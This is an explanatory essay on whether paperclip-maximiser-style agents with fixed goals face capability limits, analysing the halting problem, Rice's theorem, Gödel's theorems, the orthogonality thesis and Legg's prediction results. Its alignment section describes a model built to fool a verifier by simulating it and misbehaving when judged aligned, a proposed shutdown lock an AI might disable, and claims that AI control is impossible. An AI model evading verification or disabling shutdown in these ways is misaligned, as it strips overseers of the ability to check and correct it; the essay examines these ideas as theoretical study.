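# Limits on what a fixed-goal agent can accomplish: the arguments and their formal basis

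## What is claimed about agents with a fixed goal?

A fixed-goal agent pursues a single objective and never replaces it with another. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. AI researchers mostly use it to illustrate what a very capable machine might do with a badly chosen goal. Some writers instead argue that because such a machine can never ask whether paperclips are worth wanting, there must be tasks it can never do, however much computing power it has. The popular form of this argument often relies on the halting problem (no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop) or on Gödel's theorems (a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved). Versions of the argument make several distinct claims, which need different evidence.

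### The terms, in one small workshop

A hypothetical workshop has two closed boxes, one on the left and one on the right. One holds wire. A machine may open one box per shift, and it bends any wire it finds into paperclips.

The machine is an *agent*, meaning anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes. Its *policy* is the function from its whole history (every action and observation so far) to its next action. "Open the left box first" is part of a policy. The workshop is the *environment*, the function that returns an observation, and possibly a reward, after each action. Here the observation is either wire or an empty box. A *task* is an environment together with a condition for success. For example, the environment could be the workshop with wire in the left box, and the condition could be having at least one paperclip by the end of the shift.

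A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome or history, and the agent tries to make that number as large as possible. For the paperclip machine, the number is how many paperclips exist at the end. A *fixed goal* is a utility function that the agent never replaces.

An agent with a fixed goal always scores outcomes by the same rule, but nearly everything else about it can change. For example, a machine that finds wire on the left on Monday can try the left again on Tuesday. It can also study metallurgy, drop a plan or take up a new sub-goal.

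A task's success condition may also differ from the agent's utility function. If a customer wants a staple, the machine may be able to bend one but still not do it, because staples add nothing to its count. Claims about what a fixed-goal agent "cannot" do often confuse inability with refusal.

### Four claims under one name

- The *every-agent claim*: for each agent there is some task that it fails. The task may differ from agent to agent.
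- The *no-agent claim*: there is one task that all agents of a stated kind fail.
- The *self-knowledge claim*: an agent cannot always tell in advance what it can do or what it will do.
- The *fixity claim*: some tasks are closed to agents with a fixed goal but open to agents whose goal can change.

A proof of the every-agent claim is easily mistaken for a proof of the no-agent claim. For example, two machines in the workshop are both built to maximise paperclips, but one always opens the left box and the other always opens the right.

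| | Task L: the wire is on the left | Task R: the wire is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Left-opening machine | succeeds | fails |
| Right-opening machine | fails | succeeds |

The every-agent claim is true of this pair because each row contains a failure, but the no-agent claim is false because neither column consists only of failures. In symbols, ∀a ∃t Fails(a, t) does not imply ∃t ∀a Fails(a, t), where *a* ranges over agents and *t* over tasks. The converse holds, since a column full of failures puts a failure in every row.

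The self-knowledge claim is about whether an agent can tell in advance if it will succeed, which the table doesn't show. At the start of the shift, the left-opening machine has no information about where the wire is, so it cannot predict whether it will succeed, even on task L, where it does.

Only the fixity claim is about fixed goals. Both machines in the table have the same fixed goal, and each fails a task because it has to open a box before it knows what is inside. A third machine whose goal could change would also fail at least one of the two tasks, because it too could open only one box per shift. To support the fixity claim, a table would need a column in which every fixed-goal agent fails and at least one agent with a changeable goal succeeds.

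### Goals that a mind must be able to question

*On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, an online forum post, argues that a paperclip maximiser would be a bundle of specialised skills and not an artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with abilities about as broad as a human's. The author imagines running every algorithm that fits on finite hardware, each in a robot body inside a simulated Earth, and selecting the one with the highest expected number of paperclips. The author reasons that this algorithm could not question its goal or reprogram itself with another, because doing so would result in fewer paperclips. On this argument, it would therefore have no doubt about its purpose, have a blind spot for ethics, and be unable to fit its activity into any wider picture.

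Most of this is about which systems should be called "general". One reader replied that people normally use "AGI" for any system that can solve many kinds of problem in many environments, and that a system can do that without being able to question its final goal. In the discussion, the author also made a claim about capability, saying that an army of robots built from specialised intelligences would generally lose to an army of true AGIs, because war takes imagination, a grasp of the big picture and a sense of one's own limits.

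That is a fixity claim, and it could in principle be tested, but it is hard to reconcile with the thought experiment. The winner of the paperclip contest is by construction the best producer of paperclips on the given hardware. If imagination or a big picture helped with production over the long run, the winner would have them. Any handicap must therefore appear at some other task, and war is not an obvious candidate. As another commenter remarked, the best war-winning AI would presumably have no need to question its goal of winning. *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* even allows for a machine that doubts everything except its goal, which is the case a proof would have to start from, but it only calls the consequences uncertain.

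The physicist David Deutsch has a more developed reason for tying generality to changeable goals. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, whose *critical rationalism* holds that knowledge comes from bold guesses and criticism, and that no method can derive theories from data. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch extends this view to goals. He argues that a mind creates and revises its objectives as it thinks, as it does its other ideas, so a program that really thinks can have no fixed, testable criterion for a successful output. He contrasts such a program with chess engines, writing that every improvement since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from confining the engine's attention more narrowly to lines of play likely to reach a fixed goal. He argues that an AGI could also learn to win at chess, but could decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position instead,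 or invent a new game.

Deutsch's second argument is that nobody can specify an AGI's behaviour beforehand, because anyone who could would already have the answer. He made it in an interview with the Dutch research organisation TNO, *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022). *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes his example of a program that must produce new explanations of dark matter. If the programmers list the acceptable explanations, none of those explanations is new.

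The example works against a goal that lists its answers, but not against one that picks out answers without listing them. The rule for checkmate takes a sentence or two, and a person can write it down without knowing how to win from every position. Deutsch could reply that explanations are unlike checkmates, since he agrees with Popper that there is no criterion for the truth of an explanation. But a paperclip maximiser needs theories of metallurgy that lead to more paperclips, which doesn't require a criterion of truth. On the face of it, nothing stops it from guessing and criticising such theories as energetically as anyone else.

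Deutsch makes one plain claim about capability, which is that forcing a person's creativity into a "monomaniacal channel" makes that person worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is the hundreds of thousands of years of near-stasis in prehistory, which he attributes to cultures that trained children to dread novelty. This history is conjectural, and even if it is right, it concerns people whose elders suppressed new means as well as new ends. Someone who avoids all new behaviour will not improve a hand axe, whatever they want it for, but a paperclip maximiser has no such reason to avoid a better method.

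Deutsch also does not base his case on undecidability. The closest he comes is to say that no one can prove from an AGI's initial state, without running it, what it will never think. He presents this as a distinguishing feature of programs with open goals, so it can hardly serve as a limit on programs with fixed ones. In later remarks, reported in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he described human thinking as "primarily about choosing motivations". This also distinguishes one kind of mind from others without identifying a task that the others must fail.

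Critical rationalists have built a wider argument on these ideas, against the fear that AGI will be dangerous by default. *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, a critic's open document, paraphrases it: creative minds criticise their goals and tend to improve them, so anyone who tries to lock a goal in will either break the mind's general creativity or produce a "slave-monstrosity" whose values stay frozen. Breaking its creativity would make the mind less capable. A slave with frozen values would be a moral outrage but might still be very capable, and anyone who accepts that such a mind is a real possibility has conceded that a general intelligence with a fixed goal can exist.

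The critic expects AGIs to revise their goals too, but asks what standard they would use to judge a proposed change. A student deciding whether to become a doctor thinks about happiness, money, lives saved or his parents' love, all of which he already cares about. Someone could tell him to spend his life painting things orange instead, because the world would then contain more orange things. The reasoning is valid, but it doesn't persuade him because he doesn't care how many orange things there are. If a goal can only lose out to other goals the agent holds, then every criticism relies on some goal that is not itself being criticized at that moment. This makes a mind that can change its goals seem more like a fixed-goal mind than Deutsch's contrast suggests.

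### What kind of agent will anyone build?

In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022) asks why we should expect natural selection, or gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment by which developers train neural networks), to produce a system with a "wrapper". A wrapper is an outermost loop that aims at one final goal and decides which of the system's abilities to use, and nothing inside the loop can alter the goal. This question is easily mistaken for the fixity claim. Such a system would play chess well because of its chess routine, since a goal like "maximise paperclips" contains no information about how to win a game. Nostalgebraist observes that humans have no such wrapper and still became far more capable than the other apes.

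This is an argument that capable agents do not need fixed goals. It gives no reason to think that fixed goals make agents less capable. If anything, it suggests they don't, since abilities that can serve many different sub-goals should work as well under a fixed goal as under a changing one. The follow-up, nostalgebraist's *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), contrasts human values, which have to be revisable as beliefs are, with superintelligent agents that have the wrapper. It judges those agents far worse to create than superintelligent agents without the wrapper. That judgment assumes they would be good at getting what they want.

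In the comments, Donald Hobson pointed out that a changeable goal guarantees little. A paperclip maximiser that switches to staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat has a changeable goal, but the change involves no reflection or moral argument. Anyone who defends the fixity claim has to say which sort of change is supposed to help. They also have to address Charlie Steiner's remark, in the same discussion, that a goal with programmed-in dynamics is still equivalent to some fixed goal.

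*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, a reply from December 2022, argues instead that training can favour agents with a fixed goal. If training keeps placing an agent in very different and entirely new environments, rules of thumb that suit one setting will fail in another, so training should push towards an agent that represents the goal explicitly and pursues it everywhere. A commenter objected that a clever agent with some other goal could score equally well during training, so training could not select between the two. They disagreed about the agent's structure and which goal it would end up with, but neither suggested that a fixed goal would limit what it could accomplish.

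### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the opposing view the *orthogonality thesis* in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake.

Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis. He defines intelligence as effectiveness at achieving goals in varied situations, which avoids disputes over what deserves to be called intelligent. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to become much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long. If an agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself, the statement it must prove changes each time it becomes more capable. An agent also cannot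 function if describing its goal takes five planets' worth of material, or if checking the goal takes twenty years each time. With those exceptions removed, Armstrong holds that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

All these exceptions depend on what the goal is about or how large it is, and a fixed desire for paperclips falls under none of them. The thesis also does not guarantee that an agent will achieve its goal. In Armstrong's example, an intelligent agent can aim to disprove modus ponens (the rule that lets one infer B from A and "if A then B") within classical logic, but it will soon realise that this means showing that classical logic is inconsistent.

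For the purely theoretical case, Armstrong points to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which maximises any reward signal it is given. No computer can run AIXI, and its computable approximations need impractical amounts of computing power. For agents that could exist in the physical world, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like designer with the goal G that builds the best real-world agent it can for G. Someone who denies the thesis for G must hold that this designer would fail, and that a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail too. A general-purpose forecaster could tell any agent which action best serves G, so the denier must also hold that forecasting skill somehow disappears when it is used for the wrong goal. These consequences sound extravagant, but Armstrong himself says that his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents that people could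 actually build.

*Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page edited by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, making paperclips is a tractable problem, so some possible agent optimises for it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in its self-reflection. Goals that dictate the agent's own reasoning, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips, are an exception here too.

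Yudkowsky also describes what would refute the strong form. Suppose aliens offered a superintelligence a galaxy's worth of resources for every paperclip it made. If it took the job, it would estimate how many paperclips each policy would yield and search for one that yields many. The strong form would be false if an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake had to be less intelligent than this one, because only a defect of reflection kept it from noticing how pointless paperclips are. The comparison would bear on fixed goals only if the hired agent's own goals could change, since a superintelligence that had only ever wanted galaxies would take the job too.

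## What do the undecidability theorems prove about agents?

The halting theorem, Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems are about programs and formal systems, and none of them involves goals. Drawing a conclusion about an agent from them requires extra premises, which arguments about fixed-goal agents usually leave out.

### The halting theorem

In *Paradoxes of Impossibility*, Norton imagines a "universal crash detector" that would determine, for any program and any input, whether the program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. The proof relies on every program being a finite string of symbols. Each program can therefore be given its own number, and that number can serve as input to another program or to the program itself. Norton's version of the proof goes as follows.

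1. Suppose the detector exists, and call it HALTS. Given the number X of a program and an input Y, it always finishes. It returns 1 if program X halts on Y, and 0 if program X runs forever on Y.
2. Use HALTS as a component of another program, NEMESIS. Given X, NEMESIS first computes HALTS(X, X), which is supposed to show whether program X halts when its input is its own number. If the result is 1, NEMESIS enters an endless loop. If the result is 0, NEMESIS outputs 1 and halts.
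3. NEMESIS is a program too, so it has a number, *n*. Run NEMESIS on *n*.
4. If NEMESIS halts, then HALTS(*n*, *n*) was 0, which is wrong. If NEMESIS runs forever, then HALTS(*n*, *n*) was 1, which is also wrong.
5. So HALTS is wrong about at least one case, which contradicts the assumption that it is a universal detector.

An infinite class of yes-or-no questions is *undecidable* if no single program answers all of them correctly. The proof is a *diagonal construction*, which takes any given program and builds a question that the program fails to answer correctly.

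Each particular halting question still has a program that answers it correctly. Suppose one program always prints "halts" and another always prints "runs forever". For any given program and input, one of them prints the right answer. A program can also answer any finite list of halting questions, because it can contain a table of the answers. Norton gives a small finite case in which the diagonal construction fails to produce a new function. There are only eight ways to assign an output of 1 or 2 to each of the inputs 1, 2 and 3. If you list all eight in a table and change the entries along the diagonal, you get the function that always outputs 2, which is already in the eighth row. The table has more rows than columns, so the diagonal misses most of the rows.

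A single halting question can still be extremely hard. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and halt if it finds one. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to show that this program never halts. During that time, a one-line program that prints "runs forever" would have given the correct answer, but nobody had a proof that the answer was correct.

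Norton also shows that most functions from whole numbers to whole numbers are uncomputable, because there are uncountably many functions and only countably many programs. (A function is *computable* if some program could carry it out, given unlimited time and memory.) But nobody could state most of these functions as a task, because the finite descriptions in any given language are countable as well. The result therefore limits agents less than it might seem to.

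### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends the halting result to every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. "Never outputs an odd number" is one example. The theorem does not cover "has fewer than 100 lines" or "halts on input 0 within a million steps", and a program can easily check both.

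The proof turns a decider for any such property into a decider for halting. Let P be the property, and assume that a program which never outputs anything lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works for the property of lacking P.) Let Q be any program that has P. To find out whether a program M halts on an input *x*, we write a new program M′ that takes an input *i*, runs M on *x* and, if that run finishes, runs Q on *i*. If M halts on *x*, then M′ gives the same outputs as Q, so it has P. Otherwise, M′ never outputs anything, so it lacks P. Deciding whether M′ has P would therefore decide whether M halts on *x*.

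### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can apply. Gödel's theorems, published in 1931, concern systems that meet three conditions:

- The system is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- A program can list its axioms.
- It contains enough arithmetic. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is enough for both theorems.

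The first theorem is that any such system leaves some arithmetical statement neither proved nor disproved. The second is that no such system can prove the arithmetical statement that expresses its own consistency.

All three conditions are necessary. An inconsistent system of the usual kind is complete because it proves every statement. A system with every arithmetical truth as an axiom is also complete, but no program can list its axioms. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, proves or disproves every statement in its language.

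The first theorem is closely related to the halting theorem. Suppose a formal system proves only truths about halting and settles every halting question. A program could then decide whether any program M halts on an input *x* by listing the system's theorems until it found either "M halts on *x*" or "M does not halt on *x*". The halting theorem rules this out, so a system that proves only truths about halting must leave some halting question open. That question must be about a program that never halts, because a record of a halting program's run amounts to a proof that it halts. This argument assumes that everything the system proves about halting is true, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough.

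A statement that one system cannot prove may have an easy proof in another. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but standard set theory can prove it. (Löb's theorem, a close relative, limits what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.)

### From a theorem to a task

Spelled out, the argument by analogy looks like this:

1. No program correctly answers every question in a certain infinite class.
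2. An artificial agent is a program.
3. So there is a question in that class that the agent cannot answer.
4. Some task requires the agent to answer that question.
5. So there is a task that the agent cannot do.

The halting theorem establishes the opening premise. Treating the agent as a program is more of an idealisation than it looks, because the theorem is about a program that has unlimited memory and receives only the question as input. Norton notes that a real computer has finite memory, so some additions are too large for it, whether or not any problem is undecidable. An agent also acts on its whole history of observations. If that history includes a letter containing the answer to a halting question, an ordinary program can give the right answer.

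The theorems show that the agent's program, given a certain question and nothing else, answers it wrongly or never answers it. Concluding that the agent "cannot answer" the question is also too strong, because another program answers it correctly, and an agent with exactly the same goal could run that program. The theorems therefore support at most an every-agent claim, which is that every agent fails on some question, though not necessarily the same one.

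A single task can be impossible for every agent if it requires a proof in a particular system. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, no agent can prove its consistency from the Peano axioms alone. This limit applies equally to humans, agents with fixed goals and agents whose goals change. An agent that only wants to know whether Peano arithmetic is consistent can use set theory instead.

The argument also has to connect answering a question with achieving a goal. In *Implication of Uncomputable Problems*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, Nathan1123 (2025) suggests doing this by building a shutdown system for AI that an AI could disable only by solving the halting problem. A commenter, Viliam, replied that anyone who could build this could probably build a system that cannot be disabled at all, for example by requiring a proof that 1 = 0.

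The details of the lock support Viliam. If the lock opens for the right answer to one halting question, an agent has only two answers to try. If it uses many questions, it has to check the answers. But if the lock is a computer that correctly checks every answer to every question it might use, anyone could settle those questions by running the checking program on the answer "halts". The questions would then form a decidable class, and undecidability would add nothing to the lock's security. Its designer might still choose questions that are very hard for anyone without the checking program, but ordinary passwords and cryptography already work that way.

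Agents can also get around undecidable questions without answering them. A paperclip machine can stop a planning program after an hour and use the best plan found so far, without determining whether the program would ever finish. Charlesworth quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec on a maze-running robot that escapes from loops by detecting when it repeats its actions. He also cites software that finds proofs of halting for some real operating-system programs, developed by a team coordinated by Microsoft Research in Cambridge. No such tool works on every program, but engineers may only need one that works on the particular program they are checking.

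When the argument starts from Gödel's theorems, it has to treat the agent as a consistent formal system. Most agents are not like that, because they can act on guesses, hold contradictory beliefs and correct themselves later. A long dispute about human minds, discussed below, is mainly about whether a reasoning agent can be idealised as a formal system.

### A thousand digits of Chaitin's constant

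A comment in another online discussion gives an example of a goal that supposedly no computable agent can follow: to compute at least 1,000 digits of Chaitin's constant. The constant, usually written Ω, is the probability that a program eventually halts if you choose its bits by tossing a coin:

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), where the sum runs over every program *p* that halts and |p| is the length of *p* in bits.

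The programs must be in a language where no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum below 1. The value of Ω depends on the language.

No program can print all the digits of Ω. Given the first *n* binary digits of Ω, one can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−|p|) to a running total each time a program *p* halts, until the total reaches the number given by those digits. If another program of *n* bits or fewer halted after that, it would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Ω, which is impossible. So every program of that length that is still running will run forever. The first *n* digits therefore determine which programs of up to *n* bits halt, and a program that printed every digit would solve the halting problem.

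A thousand digits are different, because they are just one particular string. Some program contains that string and prints it. Nobody may know which program that is, but an agent that happened to have it would reach the goal immediately. Whether a computable agent can succeed depends on exactly what counts as success:

| Success condition | Can a program meet it? |
|---|---|
| Print the first 1,000 digits, with no mistakes | Yes, if the digits are written into it |
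| Keep a 1,000-digit display that may change, but is correct from some moment onwards | Yes, without any digits written into it |
| Print every digit in order, with no mistakes | No |

A program can maintain the changing display by running all programs side by side and showing the total so far. The total rises towards Ω, so its first 1,000 digits eventually become correct and stay correct, although nobody watching can tell in general when this has happened.

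A program that prints the first *n* binary digits must be at least *n* bits long, up to a constant that depends on the programming language. But 1,000 decimal digits carry only about 3,322 bits of information, which is less than half a kilobyte. An agent that fails to print them lacks that specific data, which is a much more ordinary limitation than being computable.

The busy beaver numbers, which Nathan1123 also mentions, work the same way. BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine (Turing's idealised computer) with *n* states can take before halting, when started on a blank tape. No program computes BB(*n*) for every *n*, but each value is a single number. Nathan1123 thinks BB(6) is out of reach because it is believed to exceed the number of particles in the universe. The obstacle there is the number's size, which, as Viliam replied, limits humans too.

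### Can anyone prove that an AI system is aligned?

Some researchers have used these theorems to draw conclusions about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Their results concern what people can find out about an agent, or make it do, so they imply little about what the agent itself can accomplish.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) treats an AI model as a program that turns an input into an output. Another program, the judge, takes an input and an output and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The model is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. The paper assumes that every input has at least one acceptable output and that at least one input has an unacceptable output, so some programs are aligned and others are not. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can decide,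 for every model, whether it is aligned. The paper also describes a model built to fool a given verifier. The model contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the model's own code, and produces an unacceptable output for some input if the verdict is "aligned".

Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite set of components and operations that engineers have already proved safe, and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. This gives infinitely many provably aligned systems, even though no program can sort all possible systems into aligned and misaligned ones.

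Alignment is decidable in principle for an ordinary neural network. The network does a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed length, so it always halts. If the input is L bits long, someone could run the network on all 2^L inputs and check each output with the judge, though for realistic values of L nobody could finish. Running the judge while the system is in use, and replacing any output the judge rejects with a standard acceptable one, takes less computation. The hard part is then writing a judge that captures what people want.

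They warn that an agent built by running a network in a loop may never halt, and that its alignment can then become undecidable again. They propose forcing a halt, for example with a step counter. This helps, but they also suggest that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, which is true only if the possible inputs are limited too. For example, a program could take any whole number *k*, run some machine M for *k* steps, and output "bad" if M has halted by then and "good" otherwise. This program always halts, but it outputs "bad" for some *k* exactly when M eventually halts. Since no general method can tell whether M halts, none can tell whether a program of this kind ever outputs "bad".

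Similar proofs show that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it would cause harm or whether a given form of containment would hold it.

A much stronger claim appears in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), a *PNAS Nexus* paper by Alberto Hernández-Espinosa, Felipe Abrahão, Olaf Witkowski and Hector Zenil. According to the abstract, the paper proves mathematically that misalignment is inevitable and that full control of agentic systems is impossible. An earlier preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), attributes this to Turing's universality, Gödel's incompleteness and Chaitin's work on randomness. In King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, Zenil summarises the finding as "sufficiently strong AI cannot be fully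 controlled or predicted".

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues base one argument on Gödel's incompleteness theorems in *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*. They argue that a computationally universal AI system (one that can run any program) working within a formal framework F will encounter truths that F cannot prove. The system must then rely on heuristics or outside data, which makes its behaviour unpredictable. Adding constraints only produces a larger framework that also has truths it cannot prove.

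This argument is missing several premises. A system that can run any program need not choose its actions by proving theorems in F, and its work may never involve a statement that F can neither prove nor disprove. A heuristic can also be completely predictable, as is the rule "If no proof turns up within an hour, leave the machine switched off."

Their other argument is a reduction to the halting problem. They imagine an AI agent, based on a language model, that simulates a machine M on an input *x*. If M halts, the agent's outputs settle on a constant value, and if M runs forever, the outputs keep changing. A program that could tell, for every such agent, whether its outputs settle would therefore solve the halting problem. This reasoning holds for agents in general, given unlimited memory. They also claim that the same proof shows that steering an AI's behaviour is impossible, but this does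 not follow.

An exercise at the end of Norton's chapter helps show why. He asks how a new programming language could truthfully promise that its users will never write a program that crashes, given the halting theorem. One answer is that the language only allows loops with a fixed number of repetitions. Every program in it then halts, even though no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Similarly, people can build a well-behaved agent from a restricted class, as Melo and colleagues recommend, without being able to judge every possible agent. Proving that misalignment is inevitable would require showing that every agent in every useful class is misaligned, and undecidability does not show that.

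The *PNAS Nexus* paper recommends a diverse population of AI agents that keep one another in check. Part of its argument is that, if the agents are independent, the probability that all *n* behave harmfully falls exponentially with *n*. For example, if each of ten independent agents has a 10% chance of behaving harmfully, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. However, the chance that at least one does is about 65%, so the benefit depends on the others being able to stop it. In the experiments, language models debated ethical questions for up to 50 comments, and the open models showed more varied behaviour than the proprietary ones. This difference may be useful for designing such populations, but a debate with a fixed maximum length cannot test a theorem about unlimited runs.

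### Are minds formal systems?

In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known attempt to derive a limit on machines from Gödel's theorems. The physicist Roger Penrose developed it in books from 1989 onwards. Both argued that machines have a limit that human mathematicians do not share.

Suppose a machine can prove exactly the arithmetical statements that a certain mathematician can. These statements are the theorems of some formal system F. By Gödel's first theorem, if F is consistent, there is a true statement G that F does not prove. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. She can therefore establish something that the machine cannot, so the machine does not match her. The same reasoning applies to any machine.

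The weak step is the claim that she can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional as well. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and F is supposed to capture everything she can prove. People are not obviously justified in being that confident about their own reasoning. Charlesworth cites Alfred Kempe, whose 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any flat map) was widely accepted until Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are arithmetical problems that no human proof can ever settle.

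In 1998, Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford published a reply, *Why Gödel's Theorem Cannot Refute Computationalism*. According to Charlesworth, they concluded that a generally intelligent agent could plausibly be fallible and even inconsistent, in which case the argument does not apply to it. They also objected to appeals to "the method mathematicians use to correctly decide problems". That phrase has no exact meaning, and reasoning as if it did leads to the same kind of trouble as the liar paradox.

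Charlesworth gives an example of that trouble. Let S be the sentence "No human can correctly prove that this sentence is true". If S were false, some human could correctly prove it, so it would be true, which is a contradiction. So S must be true, and it seems that no human can prove it, yet we have just done so. The paradox arises because "correctly prove" has no precise definition here. An argument that relies on what humans can "see" to be true may have the same problem.

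Even if Lucas's argument succeeded, it would show a difference between humans and machines, not between agents with fixed goals and agents with changeable ones. A machine that cannot prove G from its present axioms could adopt "F is consistent" as a new axiom and then prove G. The new system would have its own unprovable statement, but the machine would not have had to change its goal. A paperclip maximiser could add the axiom because it expected better mathematics to produce more paperclips.

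In 2006, Charlesworth first published his own result, the Comprehensibility Theorem, which is meant to apply to reasoning agents without assuming that they are infallible. In the theorem, an agent A is any function from a set of whole numbers to whole numbers. It need not be computable or consistent, and it can model a robot, a person or a group of people. The theorem also involves a program, S, that attempts to answer halting questions. S may give any number of wrong answers, and it may also fail to answer.

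He introduces the idea with a game in which two players receive the text of a program and try to decide whether it halts. A player wins by being right when the other is wrong, or by giving the right answer, proving it, and proving that the other player will not give the right answer. Roughly, the theorem is that if A can correctly deduce certain facts about how correct S is, then A can correctly deduce that S loses at least one round of this game to A.

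The round comes from a diagonal construction. For any S, there is a program S′ with these properties:

- If S answers that S′ halts, then S′ runs forever.
- If S answers that S′ runs forever, then S′ halts.
- If S never answers, then S′ runs forever.

So S never gives the correct answer about S′. An agent that can prove whether S gives a wrong answer about S′, and which answer S gives, can work out the correct answer and prove that S will not give it. Charlesworth avoids the liar-like reasoning by requiring all these proofs to be formal proofs in a system that extends Peano arithmetic and never proves a false arithmetical statement. The system has to be reliable, but the agent can make mistakes. He compares this with chess, whose rules can be perfect even though players sometimes attempt illegal moves.

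The theorem still assumes some infallibility. A may be wrong about infinitely many other things, but as the theorem is stated, A must be able to prove, for every program, whether S makes a mistake about that program. This can be very demanding even when S is trivial. If S always answers "halts", it is wrong about exactly the programs that run forever, so A would have to solve the halting problem, which no computable agent can do. The requirement is easier to meet when S comes with a general proof that it never gives a wrong answer. Charlesworth notes that the requirement could be greatly reduced, and his proof only uses what A can deduce about the single program S′.

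The theorem's main consequence for agents is that A cannot make the required deductions about an accurate simulation of itself. Suppose S is such a simulation, so that it answers halting questions just as A does. If A could make the deductions about S, it could also prove that S loses to A in some round, which is impossible because they give the same answers. Charlesworth turns this into a limit on self-understanding by adding an assumption he calls Knuth's Thesis, after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. It holds that fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. With that assumption, no agent can fully understand itself by deduction. Charlesworth takes no position on whether Knuth's Thesis is true, and he allows that his theorem may restrict only this deductive kind of self-understanding.

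## Does every agent have some task it must fail?

Computer scientists have also applied the diagonal construction directly to programs that predict or act. This yields versions of the claim that every agent must fail some task. They need fewer extra premises than the argument from undecidability, and most of the proofs are short.

### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asks whether a single program could learn to predict every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. He defines a *predictor* as a program that takes any finite string of bits and always returns a guess at the next bit, with no limits on time, memory or data. A predictor *learns* a sequence if all its guesses are correct from some point on, even if nobody can tell when that point has come.

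Every computable sequence has at least one perfect predictor. The predictor contains the program that generates the sequence, counts the bits it has seen so far, and runs the program for one more bit. But no predictor learns every computable sequence. Given a predictor *p*, Legg builds a sequence that always does the opposite of what *p* guesses:

x₁ = 1 − p(empty string), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on.

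The predictor is wrong about every bit. The sequence is computable, because a program can generate it by running *p* and flipping each guess.

For example, suppose the predictor is "repeat the last bit", with 0 as its opening guess. The first bit is therefore 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0, and so on, giving 101010…. Another predictor, "flip the last bit" with 1 as its opening guess, gets every bit of that sequence right. The sequence that defeats "flip the last bit" is 000000…, which "repeat the last bit" predicts perfectly.

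| | 101010… | 000000… |
|---|---|---|
| "Repeat the last bit" | always wrong | always right |
| "Flip the last bit" | always right | always wrong |

As with the two machines in the workshop, neither task defeats both predictors. Neither sequence is hard to predict, since a predictor that repeats the bit from two places back learns both after at most two guesses. Legg's construction then produces a new sequence that defeats this predictor, which is 11001100… if its first two guesses are 0.

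### How much a general predictor must contain

Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by its *Kolmogorov complexity* K, the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor by the length of the shortest program that computes the same guesses. The sequence ω that defeats a predictor p is hardly more complex than p, because a program can generate ω by running p and flipping each bit it predicts. Formally, K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, where the constant c is the same for every predictor, so a simple predictor fails on some simple sequence.

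It follows that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of about *n* or more. Let *p* be such a predictor. Because *p* does not learn the sequence that defeats it, that sequence has complexity greater than *n*. But the sequence's complexity is also at most K(p) + c, so K(p) is greater than n − c, however much time or data *p* has.

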